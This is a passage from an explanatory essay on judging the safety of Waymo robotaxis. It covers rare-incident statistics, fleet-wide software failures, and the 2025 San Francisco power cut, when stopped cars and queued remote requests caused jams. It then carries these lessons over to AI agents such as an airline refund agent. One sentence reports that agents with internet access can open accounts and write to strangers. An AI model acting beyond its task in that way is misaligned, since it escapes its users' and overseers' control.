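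All of this is consistent with the 82%. The cars meet thousands of ordinary conflicts a day in city driving, and the data show that they handle those well. The same data give little information about a rare situation on a different kind of road. Nobody was hurt in the eleven autumn incidents, but eleven incidents without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 24% in such incidents. That limit is higher if cars that drove in together count as one trial.

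A crash rate per mile also doesn't capture failures shared across a fleet of self-driving cars. When seven cars make the same mistake on one day, the common cause is their software. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they have no shared software through which one faulty update could affect them all.

### When stopping causes the harm

A self-driving car that can't handle a situation is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, and the waiting cars added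 to the traffic jams.

A queue like this grows quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 300. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 1,800 an hour, the queue grows by 1,200 an hour, and a car that asks for help after the first hour waits two hours for an answer. A team with capacity to spare on an ordinary day can still be too small when one event affects every car at the same time.

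Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, discusses the episode in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. When a car can't continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, and Smith has been pressing for years for a minimum standard for what qualifies. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, for cars that still need a person in the driver's seat ready to take over when asked. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them means moving certain cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately. Smith was partly speculating about the causes, and he wrote most of this before Waymo published its explanation.

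Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of cars frozen in the same way. Californian rules adopted in April 2026 let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. But a car stuck behind another one can't follow such an order.

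Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, but this safeguard had become a bottleneck. After the power cut, the company began giving the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, which meant relying more on the cars' own decisions.

### How far the comparison carries to AI agents

An airline could apply much of Waymo's method to its refund agent. It could start by limiting the agent to certain bookings, such as those for one passenger and under $1,000, and to two languages. It could then compare the agent with its clerks, adjusting for the mix of requests as Waymo adjusts for busy streets.

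That adjustment can reverse the result. Suppose clerks make mistakes on 2% of bereavement claims and 0.5% of other requests. If half of their work is bereavement claims, their overall error rate is 1.25%, and an agent with an error rate of 1% looks better. But if only a tenth of the agent's requests are bereavement claims, clerks would have made mistakes on 0.65% of those requests, so the agent is worse. The airline would also have to find the mistakes that clerks never reported, perhaps by rechecking a sample of their work.

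A general-purpose agent is much harder to judge in this way. The same agent may repair a program and plan a conference, and its users keep inventing new tasks. There is no approved operating area, no standard unit of use comparable to a mile, and no record of human error comparable to police crash records. Crashes are easy to notice and Waymo must report them by law, but an agent's mistake may go unnoticed, and its owner usually has no duty to report it. A car can only steer, brake and accelerate, whereas an agent with an internet connection can open accounts and write to strangers, as the AI Security Institute found.

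Restricting a system to approved conditions doesn't fully solve the problem, even for cars. The freeways were within Waymo's approved territory until cones were put out, and the cars had to recognise that the conditions had changed. An airline's agent restricted to simple refunds faces the same difficulty when a message that begins as a refund request turns out to be a legal complaint. A fixed rule can check the ticket price, but noticing the complaint takes judgement, so the airline is relying on the model again.

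Stopping is easier for the refund agent than for a car, because an undecided refund can wait for a clerk. Stopping is harder in the middle of a long task. If an agent halts after rebooking 90 of the 180 passengers from a grounded flight, it may have split families between two aircraft, and the clerks first have to work out who is where. The airline can prevent this by allowing the agent to stop only after it has rebooked a whole family. It can write that rule because it knows what rebooking involves. For a task that a user has just made up, nobody has worked out where the agent can safely stop.
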